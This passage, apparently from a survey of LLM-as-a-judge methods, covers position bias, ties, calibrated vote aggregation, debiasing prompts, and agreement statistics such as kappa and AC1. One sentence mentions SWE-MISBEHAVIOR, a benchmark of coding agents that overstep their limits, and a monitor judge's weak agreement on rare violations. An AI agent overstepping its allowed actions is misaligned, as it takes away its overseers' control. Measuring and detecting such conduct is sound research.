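Whitehouse and colleagues summarise their results as up to 20% inconsistent verdicts for the best pairwise judge and as few as 9% ties for the pointwise judge. The 20% figure comes from a 70-billion-parameter judge and the 9% figure from an 8-billion-parameter one, but a fair comparison needs judges of the same size. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge gives 36.8% inconsistent verdicts and the pointwise judge of that size gives 9.4% ties. For the 70-billion-parameter judges, the figures are 21.9% and 13.7%.

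Training the 8-billion-parameter judge on both orders of each pair, rather than on one random order, reduced its flips on JudgeBench from 32.9% to 27.7% but not on PPE Correctness (36.7% with one order, 36.8% with both). The consistency reward, which the judge receives only when it is right in both orders, had a larger effect on PPE Correctness. Sampling several verdicts per pair also reduced flips.

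The pointwise judge looks much better in the table partly because the measure counts every flip as an error. If pointwise ties were broken at random, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge would be right on 58.5% of PPE Correctness pairs, compared with 58.8% for the pairwise judge asked once. At 70 billion parameters, the figures are 71.9% and 72.6%. On the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, the pointwise judge would do better than the pairwise judge at 8 billion parameters (61.7% to 57.3%) and worse at 70 billion (68.3% to 70.8%). Pointwise scoring made J1 more consistent, but these results don't show that it made J1 better at telling which response was right.

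### Ties from coarse scores

J1's pointwise scores tie less often than those of a general model prompted for scores. In Landesberg's best-of-four experiment, GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, so 67% of pairs tied, compared with 16% for the reference scores.

These reference scores run from 0 to 1 and came with the dataset, from an upstream evaluation pipeline. Landesberg used them as given and didn't reconstruct them from human votes, so a judge that agrees with them may not agree with people.

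In Landesberg's matched test, direct comparison left only 3.9% of pairs tied. Scoring the responses separately had produced ties in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for the smallest gaps in reference score to 94.1% for the largest.

A judge that declared fewer ties on pairs didn't necessarily choose better among four responses. In a stricter test, Landesberg had the judge compare every pair among the four and took account of the tokens used. Comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

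A developer who wants to keep pointwise scores can make them finer by using the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, as the ordinal reward model does. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared this average with the most likely judgment for prompted models, in both pairwise and pointwise judging. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. In 30 of 40 comparisons, the average worked better when the model hadn't reasoned in writing first.

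*TrustJudge* (2025) calls a judge inconsistent if it gives two responses equal scores but names a winner when comparing them directly. For pairwise comparisons, it combines the verdict probabilities from both orders, so a weak preference for one response in one order and a strong preference for the other response in the reverse order no longer produce a tie. In a test by Feng and colleagues on 120 pairs, this raised accuracy and removed conflicts between orders. Some verdicts still changed with the wording of the prompt, and doubling the number of calls barely helped.

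### Offering the judge a tie

A developer can let the judge declare a tie instead of inferring one from conflicting verdicts. In the Google study *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, presented at ICML in 2026), Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues tested how this option affects position bias. They showed prompted models 336 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations that people had rated as tied, with each pair in both orders.

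| Judge | Tie allowed? | First | Second | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 385 | 287 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 220 | 199 | 253 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | No | 309 | 363 | – |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Yes | 322 | 318 | 32 |

Without a tie option, Gemini chose the first translation 98 more times than the second, a bias equal to 14.5% of its verdicts. With a tie option, the difference fell to 21, or 3.1% of all verdicts. The study divides instead by only the verdicts that chose a winner, which gives 5.0%. Qwen's bias towards the second translation fell from 8.0% to 0.6%, though it called very few ties. Two other judges had almost no bias even without a tie option.

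A judge can have a small overall position bias and still give inconsistent verdicts. If it always picks the response shown first on half the pairs and the one shown second on the other half, its net bias is zero, but swapping the order reverses every verdict. The set also contains only pairs without a human preference, where a tie option is bound to help most.

How often a judge calls a tie depends heavily on the prompt. Gemini's tie rate on these translations was 12.4%, 21.3% and 37.6% with three wordings of the same request. The first wording reserved a tie for translations with "the same accuracy and fluency", and the third for translations "indistinguishable in quality". DeepSeek-V3.1 varied much less, from 28.9% to 32.6%. People had called every pair a tie, so Gemini wrongly picked a winner for most pairs even with the third wording. The tie rate in the bias experiment was also 37.6%,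 so allowing ties may reduce bias less with a prompt that yields fewer of them.

A tie option also doesn't make it safe to show a judge the responses in only one order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) distinguishes pairs that a judge calls equal in both orders from pairs that it calls equal in only one. With a reflection step and an "equal" option, judges picked the same winner in both orders on 8.9% to 29.2% of pairs. On 8.6% to 27.1%, they chose "equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other. Counting each "equal" verdict separately would mix these unstable ties with the stable ones.

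### From many votes to one decision

A judge can give different verdicts on the same pair, so developers often sample several and take the most common one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures this inconsistency with a flip rate, the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one. If a judge votes 12 times, with 5 votes for A, 4 for B and 3 ties, the flip rate is 7/12, or 58%. With 9 votes for A, none for B and 3 ties, it is 25%. A wins in both cases, although the first result is nearly even.

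Dadkhahi and colleagues replace the majority vote with a rule fitted to a small set of labelled pairs. They don't use the probability of each verdict, because it is close to 1 once the judge has written its reasoning. Instead, they take half of the n votes in each order and count those for A, for B and for a tie, here written as c_A, c_B and c_T. From these they compute two features:

m = ½ ln[(c_A + 1) / (c_B + 1)]

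t = ln[(c_T + 1) / (n + 1)]

The first feature measures how far the votes lean towards A, and the second rises towards zero as ties become more common. Adding 1 to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The features go into a version of Davidson's tie model:

u = βm and η = η₀ + γt

P(A) = exp(u) / Z, P(B) = exp(−u) / Z, P(tie) = exp(η) / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to one. The term exp(η) is the tie weight δ from Davidson's model above, but here it varies from pair to pair. The parameter β sets how strongly a lead in votes affects the odds of A over B. At β = 1, those odds equal the ratio of A's votes to B's after adding 1 to each count. The parameter η₀ sets the general tendency to tie, and γ sets how strongly the judge's tie votes affect it.

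The decision depends on the cost of each mistake. Naming the wrong winner costs 2 points, and confusing a tie with a win costs 1. The expected costs are:

- choosing A: P(tie) + 2P(B)
- choosing a tie: P(A) + P(B)
- choosing B: P(tie) + 2P(A)

The rule chooses the verdict with the lowest expected loss. This means that a response wins only if its probability exceeds one half, and otherwise the verdict is a tie.

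This example applies the rule to the two sets of 12 votes, with illustrative parameters β = 1, η₀ = 1 and γ = 0.5. Both sets contain 3 ties, so t = ln(4/13) = −1.18, η = 0.41 and exp(η) = 1.51. For 5 votes to 4, m = ½ ln(6/5) = 0.09, so exp(u) = 1.10 and exp(−u) = 0.91. For 9 votes to 0, m = ½ ln 10 = 1.15, so exp(u) = 3.16 and exp(−u) = 0.32.

| Votes for A, B, tie | P(A) | P(tie) | P(B) | Cost of A | Cost of tie | Decision |
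|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.57 | Tie |
| 9, 0, 3 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.70 | A wins |

With these parameters, 8 votes to 1 would still be a win for A, with a probability of 0.52, while 7 to 2 would be a tie.

To fit the three parameters, Dadkhahi and colleagues used 5% of the labelled pairs in each task. They couldn't easily minimise the cost of the decisions directly, because that cost changes only when a decision changes, which gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They minimised a smooth measure of the probabilities instead:

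[P(B) − x]² + [P(B) + P(tie) − y]²

Here x is 1 if the label is B and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if the label is B or a tie and 0 otherwise. The measure treats a tie as lying between B and A. For the 5–4 vote, the penalty is 0.16 if the true label is a tie, 0.54 if it is A and 0.65 if it is B.

### How well the calibrated rule worked

The tests covered two translation tasks and six domains of RewardBench 2. The table gives accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash with 12 votes per pair. Accuracy here means matching a label of A, B or tie.

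| Task | Ties among the labels | Majority vote | Calibrated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English translation | 18.3% | 53.9% | 60.7% |
| English–German translation | 23.7% | 46.7% | 51.6% |
| Factuality | 53.3% | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Focus | 49.5% | 62.6% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 49.8% | 63.5% | 72.3% |
| Precise instruction following | 50.0% | 53.0% | 60.5% |
| Safety | 49.8% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
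| Ties | 71.6% | 84.2% | 91.8% |

The calibrated rule also beat four other ways of combining votes on every task, two that weight the votes by the model's confidence and two that ask the model to combine its own answers. GPT-OSS-120B and the Qwen judge showed the same pattern on RewardBench 2. The calibrated rule improved with more votes up to about 12, whereas the majority vote often stayed flat or got worse. With Gemini on factuality, for example, the majority vote's score fell from 45.0% with 4 votes to 42.4% with 12.

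Majority voting called too few ties on factuality and too many on Chinese–English translation. On factuality, it called about 6% of pairs ties, when 53% had that label. On translation, it called about 49% ties, when the true share was 18%. The wording of the prompts probably contributed, since the translation prompt made "same" the default unless one translation was significantly better. The calibrated rule lowered the share of translation pairs called ties to 33%.

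The RewardBench 2 labels are questionable, however. The researchers paired every response to a prompt with every other and labelled a pair as tied if the benchmark had accepted both responses or rejected both. Outside the Ties domain, usually only one of a prompt's four responses is accepted, so three of the six pairs combine two rejected responses. About half of the labels in those domains are therefore ties, nearly all of them between two bad responses.

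The labels count two rejected responses as a tie, a convention Lian and colleagues chose not to follow when they trained their video reward model. A judge that prefers a wrong solution with a slip in the last line to a nonsensical one has made a sensible choice, but the labels count it as an error. A rule fitted to these labels learns the convention, and this accounts for an unknown part of its lead. On factuality, answering "tie" every time would be right on 53.3% of pairs, which is 11 points above the majority vote and only 3 points below the calibrated rule.

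The translation results are better evidence, because the labels come from people. Each pair had six ratings, three from direct comparisons and three derived from detailed error annotations, and the label was the majority of the six. The rule gained 6.8 and 4.9 points over the majority vote.

Unlike a majority vote, the rule also uses information from labelled pairs. To test whether that information alone explains the gain, the researchers put the same pairs into the judge's prompt as examples. The calibrated rule still did much better on precise instruction following, the task for which they plot this comparison. Twenty labelled pairs were enough for the rule to beat the majority vote on the two tasks shown in detail. Errors fell sharply up to 60 to 80 pairs and hardly changed after 100.

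The fitted parameters don't always transfer to other data. Those fitted on Chinese–English translation worked well on English–German, but using English–German parameters on Chinese–English usually made results worse. Parameters transferred fairly well between most RewardBench 2 domains, except factuality, and poorly between RewardBench 2 and translation.

Dadkhahi and colleagues also compared the judge with each of the eight people who had rated the Chinese–English translations. They left out one rater at a time, took the majority of the others as the reference, and measured how often that rater and the judge matched it. With 2 votes per pair, the judge matched the reference more often than four of the raters did. With 12 votes, it did better than seven of them, matching the reference between 51.1% and 62.4% of the time, compared with 49.7% to 60.6% for the raters.

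Two of those seven wins were by less than one point. The comparison also favours the judge, because calibration matches its tie rate to the group's labels, while each rater uses a personal threshold for calling a tie. The result shows that a prompted judge with 12 votes and some calibration can predict a group's majority about as well as a typical member can. Neither predicts it well, since every score was below 63%.

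### Instructions that turn real differences into ties

Developers also try to remove a bias by telling the judge to ignore its cause. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this with TraceJudgeBench, a benchmark about responses that display citations. All the judges were general models prompted to act as judges.

The judges were biased toward responses with citations. In one set, the two responses had the same content, but one added source labels and a citation block that repeated evidence already given. GPT-5.5 chose the cited response in 85.8% of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. Extra length didn't explain this, because a version padded with filler text almost always lost. When strictly instructed to disregard citations, the judges correctly called every pair in this set a tie.

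Two further sets of pairs test for other effects of such instructions. In 100 "soft" pairs, both responses were right and the uncited one was slightly more specific. Human annotators mostly called these ties. GPT-5.5 chose the slightly worse, cited response in 50.5% of comparisons without a warning, and in none with even the mildest warning. In 100 "moderate" pairs, both final answers were right, but the cited response left out a necessary step in the evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete response in 91 pairs.

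The table shows how often the judges chose the complete response in the moderate pairs. Almost all the other verdicts were ties.

| Instruction | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better response | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Don't prefer a response merely because it looks cited | 100.0% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citation display, length and polish by themselves | 99.0% | 91.0% | 82.5% | 97.0% |
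| Judge correctness first, then use support as a tiebreaker | 99.0% | 71.5% | 79.0% | 43.0% |
| Call a tie if both final answers are right | 2.0% | 11.0% | 15.0% | 52.0% |
| Two-step protocol (TRACE) | 99.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 96.5% |

The collapse under the strictest instruction proves little, because that prompt demands a tie even when one response has more complete support. The result in the row above is more worrying, because that prompt allows the judge to prefer the response with better support, and three of the four judges still lost many correct decisions. A test of obvious errors would not reveal this problem, since the three commercial judges mostly remained accurate on those errors under strict prompts.

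The mildest warning worked surprisingly well. It stopped all three commercial judges from choosing the worse response in the soft pairs and lowered their scores by at most 3 points in the moderate ones. A developer could therefore start with a mild instruction, test it on pairs with a known, modest difference in quality, and strengthen and retest it only if a bias remains.

TRACE, the two-step protocol, removes the citations in a separate step before judging. In the first call, the model converts both responses into records with fixed fields, such as the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning and missing support, and leaves out source titles and citation marks. In the second, it compares the records without seeing the original responses. The three commercial judges called a tie on every pair with identical content, so the protocol removed the bias, and it didn't hide the differences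 in the moderate pairs.

This method used about four times as many tokens as a single call and cost five to six times as much, roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. The test also suits the method unusually well, because the moderate pairs differ by one missing piece of support, and "missing support" is one of the fields the first call fills in. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the first call may already do part of the judging. A difference that fits none of the fields, such as a clearer explanation, could still be lost.

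## Measuring agreement with human preferences

A judge can give stable verdicts and still disagree with the people whose preferences it should predict. To measure how often they disagree, a developer collects human labels for pairs outside the judge's training data and compares them with the judge's verdicts. The score depends on the judge and on who labels the pairs, how many people label each one, and how the developer combines their choices.

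### Choosing the human reference

*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) fitted a statistical model to the labels that three experts and five crowdworkers gave to summaries. It found different labelling habits in the two groups, even though the model had no information about who the experts were. A judge that agrees well with one group may therefore agree less well with the other.

The developer must also decide whether the right answer is one person's choice, the majority choice of several people, or a label that the annotators settle on after discussion. If 80% of readers prefer the same response on every pair and readers label independently, a judge that always picks that response will agree with a single reader about 80% of the time and with the majority of three readers about 90% of the time.

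| Reference | Judge's agreement with it |
|---|---|
| One reader's choice | 80.0% |
| Majority of three readers | 89.6% |
| Majority of five readers | 94.2% |
| Three readers, unanimous pairs only | 98.5% |

Every row uses the same judge. A majority vote outweighs most individual choices that go against the general preference, and keeping only unanimous pairs removes nearly all of them.

In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna a description of a student and prompted it to predict which of two tutoring answers the student would prefer. Two of the authors labelled the same 204 pairs without seeing the model's verdicts. The model agreed with one author on 74.0% of the pairs and with the other on 73.0%. On the 142 pairs where the two authors agreed, the model agreed with them on 83.8%.

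Discussion between annotators can correct mistakes, which should raise a good judge's score, but the agreed label no longer shows how many people disagreed at first. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, two annotators judged each item independently before resolving their disagreements, and the study helpfully reports their agreement from before the discussion.

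### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge and the reference have the same label. Some of it would occur by chance, so many studies also report Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same overall label frequencies but labelled independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for anything worse. Here is an example with 100 pairs:

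| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picks A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Person picks B | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 35 pairs, so Pₒ = 0.75. By chance, both would pick A with probability 0.50 × 0.55 and both would pick B with probability 0.50 × 0.45, which gives Pₑ = 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.50.

When the responses appear in random order and ties aren't allowed, A and B each win about half the time. Pₑ is then close to 0.5, so kappa is about twice the raw agreement minus one and adds no information beyond it. In the tutoring study, for example, the two authors agreed on 69.6% of pairs, and their kappa was 0.39.

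When one label dominates, kappa can be near zero even though raw agreement is high. Suppose A always stands for the stronger of two models. The person and the judge both pick A on 90 of 100 pairs. On five of the remaining pairs only the person picks B, and on the other five only the judge does. Raw agreement is 0.90. Expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is −0.05. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 90 of the 100 pairs, so a few disagreements about the rare label are enough to bring kappa down to about zero.

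This happens in practice when a judge looks for rare failures. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, a prompted Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file reading. On two rare kinds of violation, its kappa was −0.01 and −0.02, despite high raw agreement.

Gwet's AC1, which Kilem Gwet proposed in 2008, uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, it is

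Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the share of A labels, averaged over the two raters. Gwet assumed that raters guess only on some items, and that very lopsided labels are a sign of little guessing. In the example with the stronger model, π = 0.95 and Pₑ = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / 0.905 = 0.89. In the balanced example AC1 is 0.50, the same as kappa.

AC1 can also be high for a useless judge. If the person picks A on 95 of 100 pairs and the judge picks A on all of them, raw agreement is 95%, AC1 is 0.95 and kappa is exactly 0. The annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* also got a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one of them never varied. The judge's zero is informative, because always picking A gives no evidence that it can recognise when B is better. A developer with lopsided labels should therefore report accuracy on the rare label alongside AC1. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled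 in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) similarly uses AC1 for agreement but also counts the relevant papers that each model wrongly rejected.

### Agreement between people as a yardstick

A raw agreement of 75% may be poor on pairs where people nearly always agree with each other and excellent on pairs where they seldom do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also score below 100% against a majority label, by an amount that depends on the task. The usual point of comparison is therefore how often two people agree on the same pairs.

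A judge can agree with readers more often than they agree with each other. In the example where 80% of readers prefer the same response, the judge always picks that response, so it agrees with a reader 80% of the time. Two readers agree with each other only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, because each sometimes departs from the majority view. This is also how the prompted judge in the Google study could match a group's majority better than most individual raters did. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 models with human annotators, calls judges of this kind "super-consistent".

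Even a perfect predictor of the majority has a limit when the reference is one person's choice. If two people agree on a share h of pairs and label independently, the best possible judge agrees with one person on a share between

h and ½(1 + √(2h − 1))

The limit equals h when people agree unanimously on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. It reaches the higher value when the majority is the same size on every pair. If the reference is the majority vote of many people, the limit is close to 100% unless people are evenly split.

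Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, reported that prompted GPT-4 agreed with a human expert on 85% of pairs, while two experts agreed on 81%. The best possible score on those pairs was therefore somewhere between 81% and 89%, which puts GPT-4 close to the limit. In the tutoring study, where two people agreed on 69.6% of pairs, the best possible judge would score between 70% and 81%. (Both ranges ignore sampling error.)

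### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

A judge may seem to agree with people as well as they agree with each other just because the sample is small. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore devised a statistical test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items in most cases, and works as follows:

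1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, score that person's label by the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label, and score the judge's label in the same way.
2. Find the share of items on which the judge scores at least as high as the person, and the share on which the person scores at least as high as the judge. Equal scores count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε, which reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
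4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose that on 100 pairs the judge scores higher than the person on 12, lower on 18 and the same on 70. The judge's share is 82% and the person's is 88%. The judge wins if ε is 0.2 (t = −2.56) but not if ε is 0.1 (t = −0.73). So the same judge could replace an expensive expert but not a cheap crowdworker. A judge that passes is good enough for its price but may still be worse than the people it replaces.

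Calderon and colleagues compare judges by averaging each judge's share from step 2 over all annotators. They prove that a judge that always predicts the majority label gets an average of 1, the highest possible.

Calderon and colleagues tested six prompted models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with some form of prompting. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset of pairwise comparisons, where GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time. That failure doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than the annotators. The average MT-Bench item had only about two human labels, so leaving one person out usually left only one other to compare with. They also note that disagreement among the remaining annotators makes the test harder to pass.

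The test also requires the same annotators to label all the items, which rarely happens in large preference datasets. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures how well each set of three agrees using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of annotators. The judge passes if there is statistical confidence that its labels raise disagreement by less than 10%.

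With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset passed the test. All 18 models were general-purpose. One dataset, of image labels, had known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

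Passing the test says little about a judge when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human alpha, a measure of agreement among people, fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is 0.2 or above. Human alpha was 0.28 on MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between text responses, but 0.12 on one dataset of generated images, 0.04 on videos and 0.01 on speech.

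A judge can also pass the test for annotators as a whole but fail it for some groups. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when the labels came from all annotators. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed for every group. The other three models failed for Latinx annotators.

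### What judges have scored

The table summarises four sources of agreement figures. All leave out ties, so guessing would score 50%.

| Source | Human reference | Prompted judges | Trained judges | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | One expert's vote | 85% (GPT-4) | – | 81% |
| PPE Preference | One website user's vote | 66% (Llama 70B) | 66–77% | Unknown |
| LitBench | Reddit upvotes | 73% (best) | 72–78% | Unknown |
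| Scientists' ratings | One scientist's ratings | 53–61% | 62–69% | 61%, on another task |

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to 80 two-turn questions. Including ties, and counting GPT-4's verdict as a tie when it changes with the order of the answers, lowers GPT-4's agreement with people to 66% and people's agreement with each other to 63%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because many of the pairs were much easier to judge than a pair from two current models. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a base model that could barely hold a conversation.

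PPE Preference, the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, is harder. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built it in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* from 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 users on Chatbot Arena. The responses came from 20 popular models, most of which had already had preference training. Each pair has only one vote, so nobody can calculate from the data how often two voters would agree.

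In 2025 several leading judges, including J1 70B and DeepSeek's scalar model, scored 66% to 68% on PPE Preference. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from Liu, Zeng and colleagues reached 77.3% the same year, so noise in the votes does not limit judges to 68%.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used Reddit readers' upvotes as labels for 2,480 pairs of short stories. Older stories have had more time to collect upvotes, so the preferred story in each pair had to be the one posted later. It also needed a clear lead in upvotes, and the researchers balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones.

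The best trained judges, one scalar and one generative, reached 78%, compared with 73% for the best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training the generative judge to write out reasoning copied from GPT-4.1 lowered its score to 72%. Reasoning helped the judges that learned from their own verdicts through reinforcement learning, so the drop may be due to imitation. The subject may also be a factor, as Fein and colleagues suspect that reasoning adds noise when a judge assesses stories.

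The trained scalar judge did much worse on new stories written by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowdworkers compared the story the judge ranked first with the one it ranked last. They chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, although the best and worst of 64 should be easy to tell apart. The judge was trained on stories written by people, and crowdworkers may have different tastes from Reddit readers. Either difference could explain the drop, and both would matter to a developer using the judge to train a writing model.

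*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from experts on the subject. Scientists rated hypotheses that AI had generated from their own recent papers for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. More than 5,000 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. The researchers formed pairs only from hypotheses rated by the same scientist, so differences in strictness between scientists couldn't affect the labels.

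A scalar reward model based on Qwen3-14B agreed with the scientists on 62% to 69% of held-out pairs in biology and 62% to 67% in social science. General models prompted to compare the hypotheses directly scored 53% to 61%. Bao and colleagues conclude that their reward models exceed human agreement, but the 61.0% they use for human agreement is how often reviewers of conference papers preferred the same paper. No second scientist rated the same hypotheses, so the study did not measure how well people agree on this task.

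The study also tested a Skywork reward model from the same series as the one that did well on PPE Preference. It scored 49% on novelty, 53% on feasibility and 55% on probability, which is close to chance. How well a judge predicts chatbot users' preferences is evidently a poor guide to how well it will predict scientists' opinions of hypotheses.

### Easy and hard pairs

Agreement also depends on how clearly one response is better than the other. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the models furthest apart in quality.

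Puech and colleagues had a prompted judge vote 16 times on each pair, covering both orders of the answers. They converted each pair's votes into a probability, capped at 0.9, for the answer the judge chose more often.

| Judge's probability for its favourite | Pairs | Authors chose the favourite | Authors agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 38 | 61.8% | 55% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 78 | 66.0% | 63% |
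| 0.9 | 88 | 85.2% | 82% |

The same judge would score about 62% on a test of pairs from the first row and 85% on a test of pairs from the last. A developer therefore can't compare agreement figures from two test sets without knowing how often people agreed on each. Low confidence from the judge is also useful, because it marks many of the pairs on which people disagree. But the judge was overconfident in the middle row, where its average probability was 0.80 and the authors chose the response it rated higher only 66% of the time.

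Using a larger model made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the authors on 74.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 5 on 74.0%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-6 Luna, and all three differences are within the margin of error. A second judge from another company, TypeSafe Jev, agreed with GPT-6 Luna on 81.4% of pairs, more often than the two authors agreed with each other. Models may share preferences that people lack, so a second model's agreement with a verdict is weaker evidence for it than a second person's agreement.

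Two researchers produced all these human labels by guessing what an imaginary student would like, and one of them had written the student profiles. Real students might agree with the judge less often.

### When people may be wrong

Agreement with people is a poor target if the people make mistakes that the judge avoids. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 had probably caught some of their mistakes, but people can also give up a correct choice after reading a fluent explanation.

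*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because its questions have definite answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three annotators graded each of 1,200 model responses against a correct answer. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses without a clear consensus and formed pairs of one correct and one incorrect response.

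The table shows the kappa between prompted GPT-4o and the annotators on these pairs. The columns show which reference answer GPT-4o had when judging.

| | No reference | Its own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o answered incorrectly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a correct answer in the prompt, GPT-4o agreed well with the annotators only on questions it could answer. Adding the correct answer restored most of the agreement, so the disagreements came mainly from GPT-4o's inability to answer the questions, not from annotators' mistakes. The other four judges, all prompted, also agreed with people less on questions the judges had answered incorrectly.

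The objection is therefore strong against quick votes by people who haven't checked the facts, but much weaker against labels from experts who have the answer. A developer can use ordinary votes to test whether a judge's choices match people's tastes. For questions with a right answer, the developer should compare the judge's choices with labels from people who know it.

A reference answer helps only if it is correct. Krumdick and colleagues tested this by having five judges grade responses one at a time, on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Average kappa across the judges was 0.69 with a human-written reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had verified, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. References can also be wrong by accident. GPT-4 wrote 40 for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and 15 of them had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

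These results support Xu and colleagues' decision not to have their FARE judges write their own reference answers. J1 may have learned in training to write more reliable reference answers than a prompted model does, but Krumdick and colleagues did not test any generative judges trained for the task.

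## Scoring a judge when some pairs are tied

Leaving out ties, as most of the agreement figures above do, can change which of two judges looks better. Suppose people label 100 pairs, naming a winner in 80 and calling a tie in 20. Judge P never calls a tie and picks the right response in 60 of the 80 decided pairs. Judge Q calls a tie on 12 of the 20 tied pairs and 18 of the decided pairs, and it picks the right response in 52 of the other 62 decided pairs.

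If the developer drops only the pairs that people tied, P scores higher, 75% to 65%, because Q called ties on 18 pairs where people had a preference, and these count as errors. If the developer also drops each judge's own ties from its score, Q scores higher, 84% to 75%. Q also scores higher, 64% to 60%, if the developer keeps all 100 pairs and counts a judge's tie as correct when people tied the pair too.

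### What each score rewards

Every pair belongs to one of five groups:

| Group | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| C: people and judge name the same winner | 60 | 52 |
| D: they name opposite winners | 20 | 10 |
| H: only the people tie | 20 | 8 |
| J: only the judge ties | 0 | 18 |
| T: both tie | 0 | 12 |

The usual scores combine these counts in different ways. The last column shows what a judge would get for calling every pair a tie.

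| Score | Formula | Judge P | Judge Q | Always ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional accuracy | C / (C + D + J) | 75.0% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Half credit | (C + J/2) / (C + D + J) | 75.0% | 76.3% | 50% |
| Accuracy where both decide | C / (C + D) | 75.0% | 83.9% | undefined |
| Three-way accuracy | (C + T) / all pairs | 60.0% | 64.0% | 20% |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | (2D + H + J) / all pairs | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

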